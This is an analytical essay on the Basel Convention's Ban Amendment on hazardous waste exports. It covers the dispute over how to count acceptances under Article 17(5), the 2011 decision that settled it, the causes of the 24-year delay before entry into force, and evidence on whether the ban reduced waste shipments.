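| Short by | 76 | 63 | 44 | 40 |
| **Fixed-time approach** | | | | |
| Acceptances required | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Acceptances from parties of 1995 | 33 | 49 | 66 | 69 |
| Short by | 33 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

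Between March 2004 and October 2011, 27 more parties accepted the amendment, but the current-time requirement rose by 14, offsetting about half of that progress. From 2011 to 2019 there were 26 acceptances and the requirement rose by only seven, because few states were left to join the convention. A requirement that rises with membership causes the most delay while a treaty is young and growing quickly. Once nearly every state has joined, it works much like a fixed but very high requirement.

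If the amendment needed acceptances from three-fourths of the current parties, it would still fall short today. Nearly half of the parties that have not yet accepted it would have to do so. Seven parties have accepted it since September 2019, about one a year. At that pace, and with no new members, it would reach the threshold in the 2060s, although governments have less reason to hurry now that the amendment is in force.

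The table also shows that how many acceptances are required is a separate question from whose acceptances count, a distinction that the labels "fixed" and "current" tend to obscure. By July 2011, 69 parties had accepted the amendment, according to the European Commission's account in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)411* (2011), but many of them had joined the convention after 1995. If the parties had fixed the number at 66 and counted any member's acceptance, the amendment would have entered into force before the end of 2009. The wording they agreed on in 2011 instead requires acceptance by three-fourths of the parties of 1995 themselves, which is why the amendment still needed 17 more countries in October of that year, according to Mines and Communities (2011).

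### Where 62 and 66 came from

The fixed-time approach needs a reliable count of the parties on 22 September 1995, and the published figures do not agree. Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* lists 87. The same group's country table, as updated in April 2026, gives 90 in one passage and 87 in another (Basel Action Network does not explain the difference). Small changes in this number alter the result:

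| Parties counted | Three-fourths, rounded up | What the count contains |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 70 | Every instrument deposited by 22 September 1995 |
| 90 | 68 | No list given |
| 88 | 66 | Parties whose membership had taken effect, including the EU |
| 87 | 66 | The same, without the EU |
| 82 | 62 | No list given |

The figure of 66 can be reconstructed fairly easily from the depositary's list, which shows 93 instruments deposited by the day of adoption. Membership of the convention begins ninety days after deposit, and the instruments of Iceland (by four days), Qatar, Barbados, Papua New Guinea and Micronesia were too recent to count. That leaves 88 parties, or 87 without the EU, and those 87 match the Basel Action Network's list name for name. Three-fourths of 87 is 65.25, so 66 acceptances are needed.

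The Basel Action Network says the EU's acceptance "cannot count toward entry into force" but gives no reason. The likely source is Article 25(3) of the convention, reproduced by the legal database i-law, under which an instrument from an organisation such as the EU does not count in addition to those of its member states. That provision covers only the convention's own entry into force, but extending it to amendments makes sense, because otherwise EU members would in effect count twice. Excluding the EU's acceptance from the total makes a difference, but excluding the EU from the base does not, since three-fourths of 88 is exactly 66.

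The events of 2019 confirm that the depositary did not count the EU's acceptance. In a decision that year, the Basel Convention's fourteenth COP noted that the amendment needed only two more acceptances from parties of 1995. Without the EU's acceptance, the total then stood at 64, two short of the required 66. If the EU's acceptance had counted, the amendment would have entered into force in late November, ninety days after Saint Kitts and Nevis accepted it. It entered into force on 5 December, ninety days after Croatia's acceptance, which was the 66th without the EU's.

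The figure of 159 parties that the Office of Legal Affairs used in 2004 is inconsistent with its count for 1995. It includes the EU and Rwanda, which had deposited its instrument only two months earlier and was not yet a full party. The Office apparently counted instruments without checking whether each one had taken effect. If it had counted the parties of 1995 in the same way, it would have reached 93 and required 70 acceptances. This would have changed little, because the acceptances of the EU, Qatar and Iceland would then have counted as well. Costa Rica would have supplied the seventieth in November 2019, and the amendment would have entered into force in February 2020.

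The older figure of 62 is harder to explain. Only a base of 82 parties produces it, because three-fourths of 81 rounds up to 61 and three-fourths of 83 to 63. Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not list the parties counted, so the two possible explanations are guesses. The figure may come from an outdated count, since the depositary had exactly 82 instruments from 8 February to 7 March 1995, while governments were preparing for COP3. Or 82 may be the number of parties that took part in adopting the amendment, which would fit some delegations' argument for counting adopters.

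Wherever it came from, the figure of 62 required acceptances caused confusion when COP8 opened in November 2006, because by Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count exactly 62 parties had accepted the amendment. A delegate who trusted that figure could have concluded that the ban was about to become law. On a strict fixed-time count, the amendment was still far from entering into force, because only 43 of those 62 had been parties in 1995.

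## How did the parties settle the count in 2011?

The parties did not agree on a count at COP8 in 2006, but they agreed that they could settle it themselves. In Decision VIII/30 they recognised that many of them found the words "who accepted them" ambiguous, and they emphasised that the parties have the "ultimate power" to agree on what the convention means. They cited that principle again in the 2011 decision that ended the dispute, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*. Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand had joined the 2006 consensus, so they could hardly treat the legal advice of 2004 as final, though they could still argue that a particular reading was wrong or that the parties had not properly agreed to it.

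According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, COP8 also asked the Open-ended Working Group, which prepares the COP's decisions between meetings, to draft an agreed interpretation "in accordance with international law" for COP9.

### Could a majority decide?

The secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs what majority a decision on Article 17(5) would need, particularly if the decision departed from the depositary's usual practice. In a letter of 12 February 2007, quoted on the Basel Convention website, the Office replied that the depositary takes its own position only "on a subsidiary basis", when the parties have not made their will clear. If the parties formally agreed on an interpretation, the depositary would follow it.

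The Office was more guarded about a vote. It wrote that a majority decision would "be taken into account, together with the context", a phrase from Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention. Article 31(3)(a) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of a later agreement between the parties about its meaning. It is unclear from the published extracts how much weight a contested vote would carry, or whether the depositary would act on one. Supporters of the fixed-time approach could therefore have outvoted Japan and Canada and still not known whether the lower count applied.

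The rules of procedure allowed a vote. According to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance, but as a last resort they can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. At COP9, in Bali in June 2008, delegates argued all week over whether they could use this rule to interpret the convention. They met in a contact group, a smaller negotiating session, chaired by Jürg Bally of Switzerland.

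Many delegations, including the American one, held that an agreement under Article 31(3)(a) required consensus. An American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) also attributes this view to the depositary, though the published extracts of the 2007 letter contain no such requirement. Other delegations replied that the parties had adopted the rules of procedure by consensus, so a majority could decide under them. The Basel Action Network supported this view in its speech to the meeting, *Intervention BAN Amendment*, and repeated Norway and the EU's point that the parties are "masters of the Convention".

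The attendance figures support the first group's position. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 June 2008* (2008) records 96 parties in the final report on credentials, including those whose papers were missing or unchecked. If all 96 had voted, 64 could have carried the decision. That is little more than a third of the convention's 170 parties at the time, so it would be hard to call the result an agreement between the parties.

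Supporters of the fixed-time approach also disagreed about the count. Some thought 62 acceptances were required and counted those of every party, so they believed that the amendment, with 63, already had enough. Others counted only acceptances from those that had been parties in 1995. Japan, Canada, New Zealand and India opposed the fixed-time approach and pressed for 128 acceptances, according to a Basel Action Network release in beSpacific's *United Nations Waste Treaty Postpones Long Awaited Toxic Waste Dumping Ban*.

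Bally tried a compromise text in evening talks and reported on the last morning that it had failed. In Decision IX/25, the COP returned the draft to the working group with the rival versions still in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The brackets covered both what Article 17(5) meant and how to decide its meaning. One version referred to the voting rule, and another required consensus or the absence of opposition.

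### The initiative led by Indonesia and Switzerland

Rachmat Witoelar, Indonesia's environment minister and the president of COP9, tried to advance the ban without settling the legal dispute. In a statement annexed to Decision IX/26, he noted that the parties had no consensus on the count, but he did not propose a count himself. He asked governments to speed up their acceptances and, in the meantime, to pursue the ban's aims through "country-led initiatives". His examples included precise customs codes, better tracking of shipments, and national laws with the same objectives as the amendment.

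The parties committed to very little. They acknowledged the statement and invited one another to consider it "wherever possible". Some supporters of the ban still feared that such initiatives would replace entry into force. Witoelar had tried to address this concern by writing that his proposal was without prejudice to efforts to bring the amendment into force.

In the closing session, Switzerland offered to organise informal talks with Indonesia about the substance of the ban rather than the legal question. Switzerland had sided with the ban's supporters on the count at COP8, but its offer gave both sides something to discuss besides Article 17(5), and both welcomed it. The African Group asked for the talks to take place before COP10, China agreed to attend, and Canada called the initiative an opportunity to continue constructive discussion.

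The talks dealt with the shipment of hazardous waste to countries that could not handle it safely, which critics of the ban also recognised as a problem. By July 2011 Indonesia and Switzerland had draft recommendations, and the European Commission proposed that the EU support the one on Article 17(5). According to the Commission's summary on EU Monitor, that draft combined the fixed-time approach with assurances that it would not affect other environmental treaties or oblige any party to ratify an amendment. The sponsors had therefore offered these concessions before the COP met.

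### How the package worked

COP10 met in Cartagena, Colombia, from 17 to 21 October 2011. Bakary Kante, who had gavelled the amendment through in 1995, spoke at the opening for the UN Environment Programme and hoped that the initiative would open a way to entry into force. The draft decision had seven parts. InforMEA has the text that the parties adopted as Decision BC-10/3:

| Part | Main content |
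|---|---|
| A. Ban Amendment | The interpretation of Article 17(5), and help for parties that want to accept the amendment |
| B. Sound management | A group of 30 experts, six from each UN region, to draft a framework for handling waste safely |
| C. Legal clarity | A study of disputed terms, such as "waste", "re-use" and "second-hand goods" |
| D. Regional centres | Training, and meetings to help parties accept the amendment or ban imports themselves |
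| E. Illegal traffic | Closer cooperation between enforcement networks and with customs authorities |
| F. Import bans | Model legislation, and lists of the wastes that each country prohibits |
| G. Capacity | Work on countries' practical needs, and a request for a study of the effects on health |

Critics of the ban had reasons to want several of these parts. Part B, for example, began work on standards for safe treatment, and critics had long considered safe treatment a better test than OECD membership. Even part A had something for them, because its introductory paragraphs describe the ban as "one way" of protecting countries that cannot manage the waste they receive, and mention others, including stricter use of the convention's consent procedure.

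Japan tried to separate the ban from the other six elements of the package, telling the meeting that it was different in nature, and joined India in asking for more discussion of Article 17(5). A contact group on the whole package, chaired by Osvaldo Álvarez of Chile, decided to deal first with the parts that did not concern the ban. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 October 2011* (2011) describes several small compromises over wording. For example, a few delegates objected to asking the regional centres to "encourage" parties to ratify the amendment, and the group settled on "assist".

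When the group discussed Article 17(5), most delegates accepted the fixed-time approach. One asked how this fitted with the contrary advice from the Office of Legal Affairs. The group heard that the COP had the legal authority to choose an interpretation, and eventually everyone agreed.

The parties discussed the ban last, so its critics knew what they would lose by blocking it. Reporters for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that Japan, Australia and Canada accepted the count to avoid endangering the whole package. The governments' conduct fits this interpretation. Japan and Canada both wanted to help develop the guidelines on sound management, and Japan set aside $200,000 for the work.

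The critics were also giving up less than the long dispute might suggest. Many delegates expected entry into force to change little in practice, because most parties, notably those in the EU, already applied the ban. The ban did not cover the growing trade among developing countries, and a government that disliked it could still decline to accept it, as in 1995. But many delegates felt it was "COP10 or never", and refusing again would have meant blocking a broad agreement eight months before a UN summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro.

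### What the parties agreed

The parties adopted Decision BC-10/3 at the last plenary session on 21 October without changing the text, and delegates gave it a standing ovation. In the operative paragraph, they agreed that an amendment enters into force only with "the acceptance of three-fourths of those parties that were parties" when the COP adopted the amendment. This rule covers every amendment under Article 17, not only the ban. It would help a new amendment very little, because few states are left to join the convention.

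The parties attached two limits to their interpretation. First, they agreed on it "without prejudice to any other multilateral environmental agreement". Other treaties, such as the Kyoto Protocol, also leave the date of the count open, so a government that supported BC-10/3 could still insist on the current-time approach under those treaties. Second, the parties noted that the interpretation "does not compel any party to ratify the Ban Amendment". Article 17 already guaranteed this, but the wording let a delegation tell its government that the new count had created no obligation to stop exports.

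After the adoption, Japan, Australia and New Zealand said they would have preferred the current-time approach, which the Office of Legal Affairs had advised. Japan and Australia stressed that they had accepted the other approach for the Basel Convention alone. Japan also repeated that changes in technology and trade might make the ban ineffective, and warned that the ban could increase illegal traffic.

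BC-10/3 contains neither a number nor a list of the parties of 1995. The EU told the meeting that 17 more ratifications were needed. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaign group, reached the same number in *Rich nations can't dump toxic waste on poor nations*, but by subtracting 51 acceptances from a requirement of 68 instead of 49 from 66. Because the results matched, the different base figures caused no dispute that week. The centre reported that the remaining ratifications were expected to take two to three years.

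### Interpretation or amendment?

The wording of Article 17(5) is the same as it was before 2011, but the secretariat now prints the agreed interpretation after it on its Basel Convention page on amendments. No party had to ratify decision BC-10/3. But if the decision changed the clause instead of interpreting it, the parties should have followed the amendment procedure, which requires six months' notice and individual acceptances.

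Amending Article 17(5) could not have ended the deadlock, because the amendment would itself have had to enter into force under Article 17(5). The parties would first have had to agree on the count they were trying to fix. This explains why they chose to interpret the article instead, but practical need does not establish that the choice was lawful.

The most useful legal test came later, in the *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2018. Under Conclusion 11, the effect of a decision by a conference of parties depends mainly on the treaty and any rules of procedure. The decision counts as an agreement under Article 31(3) so far as it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" about the treaty's meaning, whatever procedure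 the parties used to adopt it, including consensus.

BC-10/3 easily meets the formal part of this test. The parties named the paragraph they were interpreting, used the word "agrees" and said what the paragraph should mean. Many conference decisions are much vaguer about whether they interpret a treaty or only recommend a way of applying it.

The wording of Article 17(5) causes more difficulty. The drafters wrote "Parties who accepted them", and BC-10/3 replaces this with a description of everyone who was a party on a certain date. A critic could fairly call that redrafting, although any workable count, including the current-time approach, has to add something to the clause. Down To Earth reported that the Center for International Environmental Law, a group of environmental lawyers, argued at COP10 that the fixed-time approach fitted the rules of treaty interpretation better. The Commission's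 seventh conclusion also favours the parties. Under that conclusion, parties who agree on a treaty's application are presumed to intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it. The presumption would be much weaker if the original clause had been clear. For example, if Article 17(5) had said "three-fourths of the Parties at the time of each deposit", the decision would have contradicted it.

Another objection concerns consent. Article 31(3)(a) refers to an agreement between the parties, which normally means all of them, and the Commission accepts that consensus at a meeting can fall short of agreement in substance. The statements by Japan, Australia and New Zealand are therefore important evidence, and on balance they support the decision. All three said they would have preferred a different approach, but none denied having agreed to the fixed-time approach, and Japan and Australia expressly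 said they had adopted it for this convention. Unlike Russia in 1995, none of the three rejected the text.

In a case against Japan over whaling, Australia relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. The International Court of Justice held in 2014 that these resolutions did not amount to an agreement on interpretation, because many had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. A fixed-time decision that Japan had voted against in Bali would have had the same weakness.

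The agreement of parties absent from COP10 is harder to establish. They had known about the dispute for years and could have objected afterwards, but their silence is weaker evidence than a statement would be. The law does not seem to require perfect proof. The International Law Commission's 2014 draft commentary discusses a case against Turkey in which the European Court of Human Rights relied on "practically universal agreement" among governments, although two of them may have been exceptions. The Commission inferred that interpreters have some leeway in deciding whether the parties have agreed. That case concerned states' practice, not a conference decision, so it supports BC-10/3 only by analogy.

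It is also debatable whether a COP has the authority to interpret its treaty. The agreement that set up the World Trade Organization expressly lets its members adopt interpretations by a three-fourths majority, but the Basel Convention has no equivalent clause. The reply is that the authority belongs to the parties, as they had emphasised in 2006, and that they used it at COP10. This reply depends on consensus, because parties that rely on their general power to agree need everyone's agreement, or something very close to it, whereas a conference with a special power to interpret could use it over a minority's objections.

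The decision also excluded states that had joined after 1995 from the count. But those of them present in Cartagena could have blocked it, and they had no right to stop other countries from accepting stricter rules among themselves.

Even a valid agreement of this kind does not conclusively determine a treaty's meaning. In a 2014 UN report, the Commission's rapporteur called such agreements "authentic means of interpretation" because they come from the parties themselves, but Article 31 still requires an interpreter to weigh them alongside the treaty's text and purpose. In practice, the depositary's view mattered most, because it would announce the date of entry into force. The Office of Legal Affairs had promised in 2007 to follow a formal agreement, and the parties adopted one in BC-10/3.

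## Why did entry into force take twenty-four years?

Most of the delay came from a high threshold, and from governments that favoured the ban, or had no quarrel with it, but took many years to accept it. Accounts from October 2011, when the parties settled how to count acceptances under Article 17(5), blame the dispute over that article for the delay up to then. The Basel Convention secretariat made the claim in the title of its press release, *Historic agreement ends 15 year deadlock over banning North-South movements* (2011), and Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that legal uncertainty had stalled the amendment. The dates on which governments deposited their acceptances support only a small part of this explanation, and the amendment took eight more years to enter into force after the parties settled the dispute.

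### The record of acceptances

The table gives the running total of acceptances at the end of each year, using the dates in the United Nations Treaty Collection. The "1995 parties" are the 87 states whose acceptances counted under the fixed-time approach, which required 66 of them to accept. The EU's acceptance appears only under "All".

| Year | All | 1995 parties | Year | All | 1995 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
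| 1996 | 1 | 1 | 2008 | 64 | 43 |
| 1997 | 8 | 7 | 2009 | 68 | 46 |
| 1998 | 12 | 10 | 2010 | 69 | 47 |
| 1999 | 17 | 13 | 2011 | 72 | 49 |
| 2000 | 22 | 17 | 2012 | 73 | 49 |
| 2001 | 27 | 21 | 2013 | 77 | 53 |
| 2002 | 35 | 26 | 2014 | 80 | 53 |
| 2003 | 43 | 32 | 2015 | 85 | 56 |
| 2004 | 55 | 40 | 2016 | 88 | 59 |
| 2005 | 61 | 42 | 2017 | 93 | 63 |
| 2006 | 63 | 43 | 2018 | 95 | 64 |
| 2007 | 63 | 43 | 2019 | 98 | 67 |

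Acceptances came steadily until 2005, with the most in 2004. Only eight parties accepted from 2006 to 2010, and none did between October 2006 and November 2008. The pace picked up after 2011 but never returned to its 2002–2004 level.

### Did the dispute hold it up?

When the parties agreed on how to count acceptances in October 2011, the amendment had 71 acceptances and was 17 short under the fixed-time approach and 63 short under the current-time approach. Even if they had agreed on either approach in 2004, the amendment would not have been in force by then.

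Some supporters thought that any 62 acceptances were enough, a looser reading than either main approach supports. On that reading, the dispute delayed entry into force by thirteen years, because Kuwait supplied the 62nd acceptance in May 2006 and the ban should have become law that August.

The dispute could also have caused delay indirectly, by making acceptance seem pointless. A government that expects an amendment to enter into force soon has a reason to hurry its own acceptance through parliament. It has less reason to hurry if the amendment is sixty acceptances short of a rising target. The Basel Action Network warned COP9 in 2008 that a requirement of 130 acceptances would be a "death sentence" for the ban.

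The timing gives this idea some support. The two years without an acceptance began a month before COP8, where governments argued openly about the count, and ended five months after COP9 failed to resolve the dispute. No country that was a party in 1995 accepted the amendment between May 2006 and March 2009.

Other dates fit less well. The UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in March 2004 that the current-time approach applied, yet 17 parties accepted the amendment between then and the end of 2005, a faster pace than before the advice. Acceptances also resumed before the parties had settled how to count them, with eight between June 2008, when the president of COP9 asked governments to speed up, and October 2011. In the decision that settled the count, reproduced by the Basel Convention, the parties welcomed the activities that followed that request. Political attention seems to have helped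 even while the legal question remained open.

If the settlement worked by making acceptances count, it should have encouraged mainly the parties of 1995, because later members' acceptances no longer affected entry into force. The parties of 1995 did speed up, from about 1.2 acceptances a year between 2006 and the settlement to about 2.2 a year afterwards. But later members sped up at least as much in proportion, from three acceptances in almost six years to nine in almost eight. The numbers are small, but they suggest that publicity and practical help mattered more than whether an acceptance counted.

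By a rough calculation, the dispute probably accounts for no more than three or four of the twenty-four years, even if it caused the whole slowdown. Suppose the parties had agreed on the fixed-time approach at the end of 2005, when 42 of the 1995 parties had accepted the amendment, and the rest had then followed at the pace seen after 2011. The remaining 24 acceptances would have taken about eleven years, so the amendment would have reached the threshold in early 2017, two and a half years earlier than it did. Acceptances might have come faster at first, because more governments were still undecided in 2006 than in 2011. Allowing for that moves the date to early 2016.

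### Supporters who took their time

Ratification can be slow even without opposition, as it was among the EU's members. The EU backed the amendment in 1995, accepted it as a body in September 1997 and applied the ban under its own rules, so a member state gave up almost nothing by accepting it too. Six of the fifteen members had accepted it by the end of 1997. Germany took until 2002, France until 2003, Italy and Ireland until 2009, and Greece until July 2010.

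Developing countries that had campaigned for the ban were no quicker to accept the amendment. Sri Lanka, whose delegate had led the G-77 at COP2, accepted it in January 1999. Indonesia did so in October 2005, three years before it began working with Switzerland to end the deadlock. Senegal has still not accepted it, although Bakary Kante of Senegal presided over its adoption in 1995. India, whose delegate told rich countries in 1992 to keep their own waste, has not accepted it either.

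The amendment's design helps explain the delay. It restricts only exports from Annex VII countries. The Basel Convention secretariat's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* notes that the amendment does not expressly give importing states any rights or obligations. Germany's acceptance therefore protects Pakistan, but Pakistan's own acceptance would not stop shipments from Japan, which has not accepted the amendment. Before 2019, a developing country's acceptance was useful mainly because it counted toward the threshold for entry into force, and it counted only if the country had been a party in 1995.

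A later campaign in the Philippines misjudged the effect of ratification. IPEN's *Advocating for Ratification of the Basel Ban Amendment*, a page by an international network of environmental groups, quotes Philippine campaigners who called ratification part of the country's best legal protection against waste trafficking and mentioned illegal shipments from Canada, Hong Kong and South Korea. Philippine acceptance would not have obliged any of the three to stop exporting, because Canada and South Korea have not accepted the amendment and Hong Kong is outside Annex VII.

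The countries that would have to stop exports accepted the amendment faster than the rest. By October 2011, 36 of the 87 parties from 1995 were in Annex VII, and 29 of those had accepted, compared with 20 of the other 51. The seven Annex VII countries that had not accepted were Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and South Korea, and none did before the amendment entered into force. They could not block it alone, because it could enter into force without 21 of the 87 parties. But without these seven, the last 17 acceptances all had to come from the 31 remaining countries, which had little to gain by accepting.

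### The last seventeen acceptances

Observers in 2011 expected the 17 remaining acceptances within two to three years, or two to five according to a summary published with a news article by Morrison and Carsten (2011). Only four had arrived three years after the settlement, and ten after five years.

The 38 parties of 1995 that had not accepted by October 2011 divided as follows, according to the UN list and the Basel Action Network table of April 2026:

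| Outcome | Countries |
|---|---|
| Accepted in time to count (17) | Saudi Arabia, Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala (2013); Peru, Seychelles, El Salvador (2015); Iran, South Africa, Antigua and Barbuda (2016); Guinea, Maldives, Malawi, Lebanon (2017); Namibia (2018); Saint Kitts and Nevis, Croatia (2019) |
| Accepted after the threshold was met (3) | Costa Rica (2019), Mexico (2022), Brazil (2023) |
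| Still outside, in Annex VII (6) | Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
| Still outside, not in Annex VII (12) | Bahamas, Bangladesh, Comoros, Cuba, Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Pakistan, Philippines, Russia, Senegal, United Arab Emirates, Viet Nam |

Several governments that did not join the amendment had objected to its substance. Canada, Japan and India objected mainly over the recycling trade, and Russia rejected the text from the start. The agreement on how to count acceptances did not resolve any of these objections.

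Elsewhere the obstacles seem to have been more ordinary. In the 2011 decision, the parties referred to countries "facing legal and technical difficulties" with ratification, and invited studies of how accepting the amendment would affect particular countries. Officials from Brazil, Guinea, Iran, Mexico, South Africa and Viet Nam discussed such barriers at a meeting described in the Basel Convention's *Third Global workshop on the facilitation of the entry into force*. They concluded that the amendment was a critical issue but governments had not always given it priority.

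Some African governments may have felt that the Bamako Convention, a 1991 treaty that prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa, already gave them what they needed. Comoros, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Senegal all belong to it. But so does Côte d'Ivoire, which accepted the amendment in 2013, so membership can't be the whole explanation.

Supporters tried to deal with the practical obstacles. At COP10, Norway presented a programme under the Nordic Council to help other countries ratify. In their decision, the parties cited this "Nordic Initiative" as an example of the help they wanted. The secretariat offered legal advice, documents for decision-makers, workshops, webinars, and help drawing up national inventories of hazardous waste. Governments had to ask for this help, and it depended on available funding.

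The secretariat aimed its support at countries that had been parties to the convention in 1995, since only their acceptances could bring the amendment into force. The Basel Convention's *First global workshop on the facilitation of the entry into force* lists 17 countries as targets for a meeting in Senegal. None belonged to the OECD, so the organisers were evidently not trying to win over the rich countries that opposed the amendment. Nine of the 17 accepted by September 2019. Eight of the 14 other 1995 parties that were outside Annex VII and had not yet accepted in 2011 also did so by that date, a slightly higher share.

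This comparison can't show that the help was useless, because later workshops also reached countries missing from the first list. Five of the six countries at the third workshop have since accepted the amendment, though Mexico and Brazil did so too late to count toward entry into force. But governments that send officials to a ratification workshop are probably more willing than most to ratify, so it is hard to credit the workshop for these acceptances.

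### September 2019

The last two acceptances came from Saint Kitts and Nevis on 29 August and Croatia on 6 September. Croatia had belonged to the EU since 2013 and was already subject to the EU's export ban, so its acceptance, like many earlier ones, formalised a rule that the country already had to follow.

Croatia's acceptance was the 97th overall and the 66th that counted toward bringing the amendment into force. The other 31, nearly a third of the total, came from the EU and from 30 states that became parties to the convention after the amendment was adopted. The amendment would now apply to those parties as well.

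In *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent* (2019), the Basel Convention secretariat credited the amendment's entry into force to the initiative by Indonesia and Switzerland, its own help to individual governments and the work of campaigners. The Basel Action Network's *Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries Becomes Law* (2019) listed ten large countries that had not yet accepted the amendment, including the United States. Only Mexico and Brazil have done so since.

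The amendment entered into force on 5 December 2019, ninety days after Croatia's deposit, for the 97 parties that had accepted it by then. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of transboundary Movements* lists 19 February 2020 for Costa Rica, which had deposited its acceptance only on 21 November.

### What a different threshold would have done

The same acceptances, deposited on the same days, would have brought the amendment into force at very different times under other rules:

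| Requirement | Acceptance that would have met it | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 20 acceptances from any parties, as for the convention itself | Czech Republic, February 2000 | May 2000 |
| More than half of the parties of 1995 (44) | Italy, March 2009 | June 2009 |
| Two-thirds of the parties of 1995 (58) | South Africa, June 2016 | September 2016 |
| Three-fourths of the parties of 1995 (66) | Croatia, September 2019 | December 2019 |
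| Three-fourths of all current parties | None so far | Not in force |

Governments might have behaved differently under another rule, so the dates are only a guide, but the differences between them are much larger than the three or four years of delay that the dispute could have caused. With a simple majority of the parties of 1995, the ban would have become law ten and a half years earlier. The last eight acceptances, which raised the share from two-thirds to three-fourths, took more than three years.

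High thresholds cause long delays partly because the keenest governments accept first. Later acceptances then have to come from countries that are less interested, busier with other matters or opposed. By 2011 most of the exporters willing to accept the Ban Amendment had done so. Reaching the threshold took another eight years and depended on countries such as Malawi and the Maldives, on which the amendment imposed no export ban.

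Under the current-time approach, the amendment would not be in force today. It has 104 acceptances and would need 144, three-fourths of the 191 parties given in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The share of parties that had accepted it did not reach one half until the end of 2017 and is now about 54%. Even if the rich opponents (Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) all accepted, the amendment would still be 34 acceptances short.

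## What did the delay change in the waste trade and in the treaty?

The delay changed very little for waste exports from the European Union, because EU law banned them from 1998, almost twenty-two years before the amendment entered into force. It had a clearer effect on the treaty, because the parties agreed not to change the list of restricted countries until the amendment took effect.

### The EU's own ban

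The EU banned these exports in two steps, the first before the amendment existed. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 259/93* (1993) prohibited exports of waste for disposal to countries outside the Community, except to Basel parties in EFTA, a small bloc of European countries. It also banned all waste exports to the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that had a trade and aid treaty with the Community. It still allowed exports for recycling to other poorer countries, under conditions. The rules took effect on 6 May 1994, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing common rules and procedures* (1995).

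The second step closed most of that gap. From 1 January 1998, *Council Regulation (EC) No 120/97* (1997) allowed exports of listed hazardous wastes for recovery only to countries in the OECD's control system. The Council of the European Union acknowledged that the Community's definitions of hazardous waste did not fully match the convention's, so some waste covered by the ban might still have left the Community. It therefore combined two existing lists into a new one and told the Commission to keep it up to date. The regulation also ended recovery exports under separate Article 11 agreements, which Australia believed the amendment still allowed.

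The regulation applied directly in every member state, so those that were slow to accept the amendment, such as Germany and Greece, did not keep the trade open. The EU deposited its own acceptance on 30 September 1997, eight months after changing its law. According to EU Monitor, a 2006 regulation continued the ban.

### Did the ban reduce shipments?

Two economists, Kellenberg and Levinson, ran the most detailed test in *Waste of Effort?* (2013), a working paper that a journal published the following year. They used United Nations trade statistics for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008 and added up 60 customs categories described as waste, scrap, slag, residue or ash. Each of their 46,149 observations is the tonnage that one country sent to another in one year.

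After Annex VII countries accepted the ban, their average yearly shipment to a country outside the annex doubled to about 34,000 tons. The increase, about 17,300 tons, was almost the same as the increase in shipments to other Annex VII countries, which the ban did not restrict. These raw figures look bad for the ban, but world trade in waste was growing so quickly that the ban could still have slowed the growth in shipments.

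To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Kellenberg and Levinson used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. They then added controls in stages:

| Controls | Change in exports from Annex VII to other countries when the exporter accepts |
|---|---|
| Economic size, distance, other ties and worldwide changes from year to year | 33% lower |
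| Anything particular to the exporter or the importer in a given year | 33% lower |
| The same, plus lasting features of each pair of countries | About 15% lower, not statistically significant |

The last row compares waste trade between the same two countries before and after the exporter accepted the ban. Most of the apparent effect disappears, which suggests that governments were more willing to accept the ban if they had never sent much waste to poorer countries. Kellenberg and Levinson concluded that the ban had no effect on Annex VII exporters. Their estimate does not support a conclusion that strong, because the 15% fall they found could be due to chance but could also be real.

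One effect did appear in a narrower set of 20 categories that consist almost entirely of hazardous waste. In these categories, shipments from Annex VII countries were 44% lower once the importing country had accepted the amendment. The amendment puts no duty on importers, so the most likely explanation is that governments that accepted it also tightened their own import rules, which they could have done without any treaty. This was one significant result among many estimates, so it needs confirmation.

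The customs data are a weak measure of the hazardous waste trade. They count a crushed car as scrap whether or not it is hazardous, but the convention treats it as hazardous only if its oil and other fluids have not been drained. Trade in the 60 customs categories had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the hazardous waste trade that governments report under the convention. For the 20 supposedly more hazardous categories, the correlation was 0.37. A real fall in hazardous shipments could easily go unnoticed among millions of tons of ordinary scrap metal.

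The convention, as distinct from the ban, may have redirected waste trade more than it reduced it. In the narrower data, shipments between two countries were 48% higher once both had joined. Deltas and Thakur (2023) offer an explanation in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, a set of conference slides with preliminary results. Members are not allowed to trade hazardous waste with non-members, so joining cuts a country off from most of its partners if the convention has few members, but opens markets if it has many. They estimated that when half of the world's countries belonged, joining reduced a country's waste trade with members by 23% and with non-members by 62%. At 90% membership, joining nearly tripled its trade with members.

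### The problem of the starting date

The EU's early ban makes any before-and-after comparison difficult. Kellenberg and Levinson took their dates from the convention's list of ratifications, which shows that Germany accepted in 2002 and France in 2003. The study therefore counts the years from 1998 until then as years without a ban, although EU law already prohibited the exports. Italy, Ireland and Greece accepted after the data end, so the study treats them as never restricted, although their exporters had been under the EU ban for eleven years.

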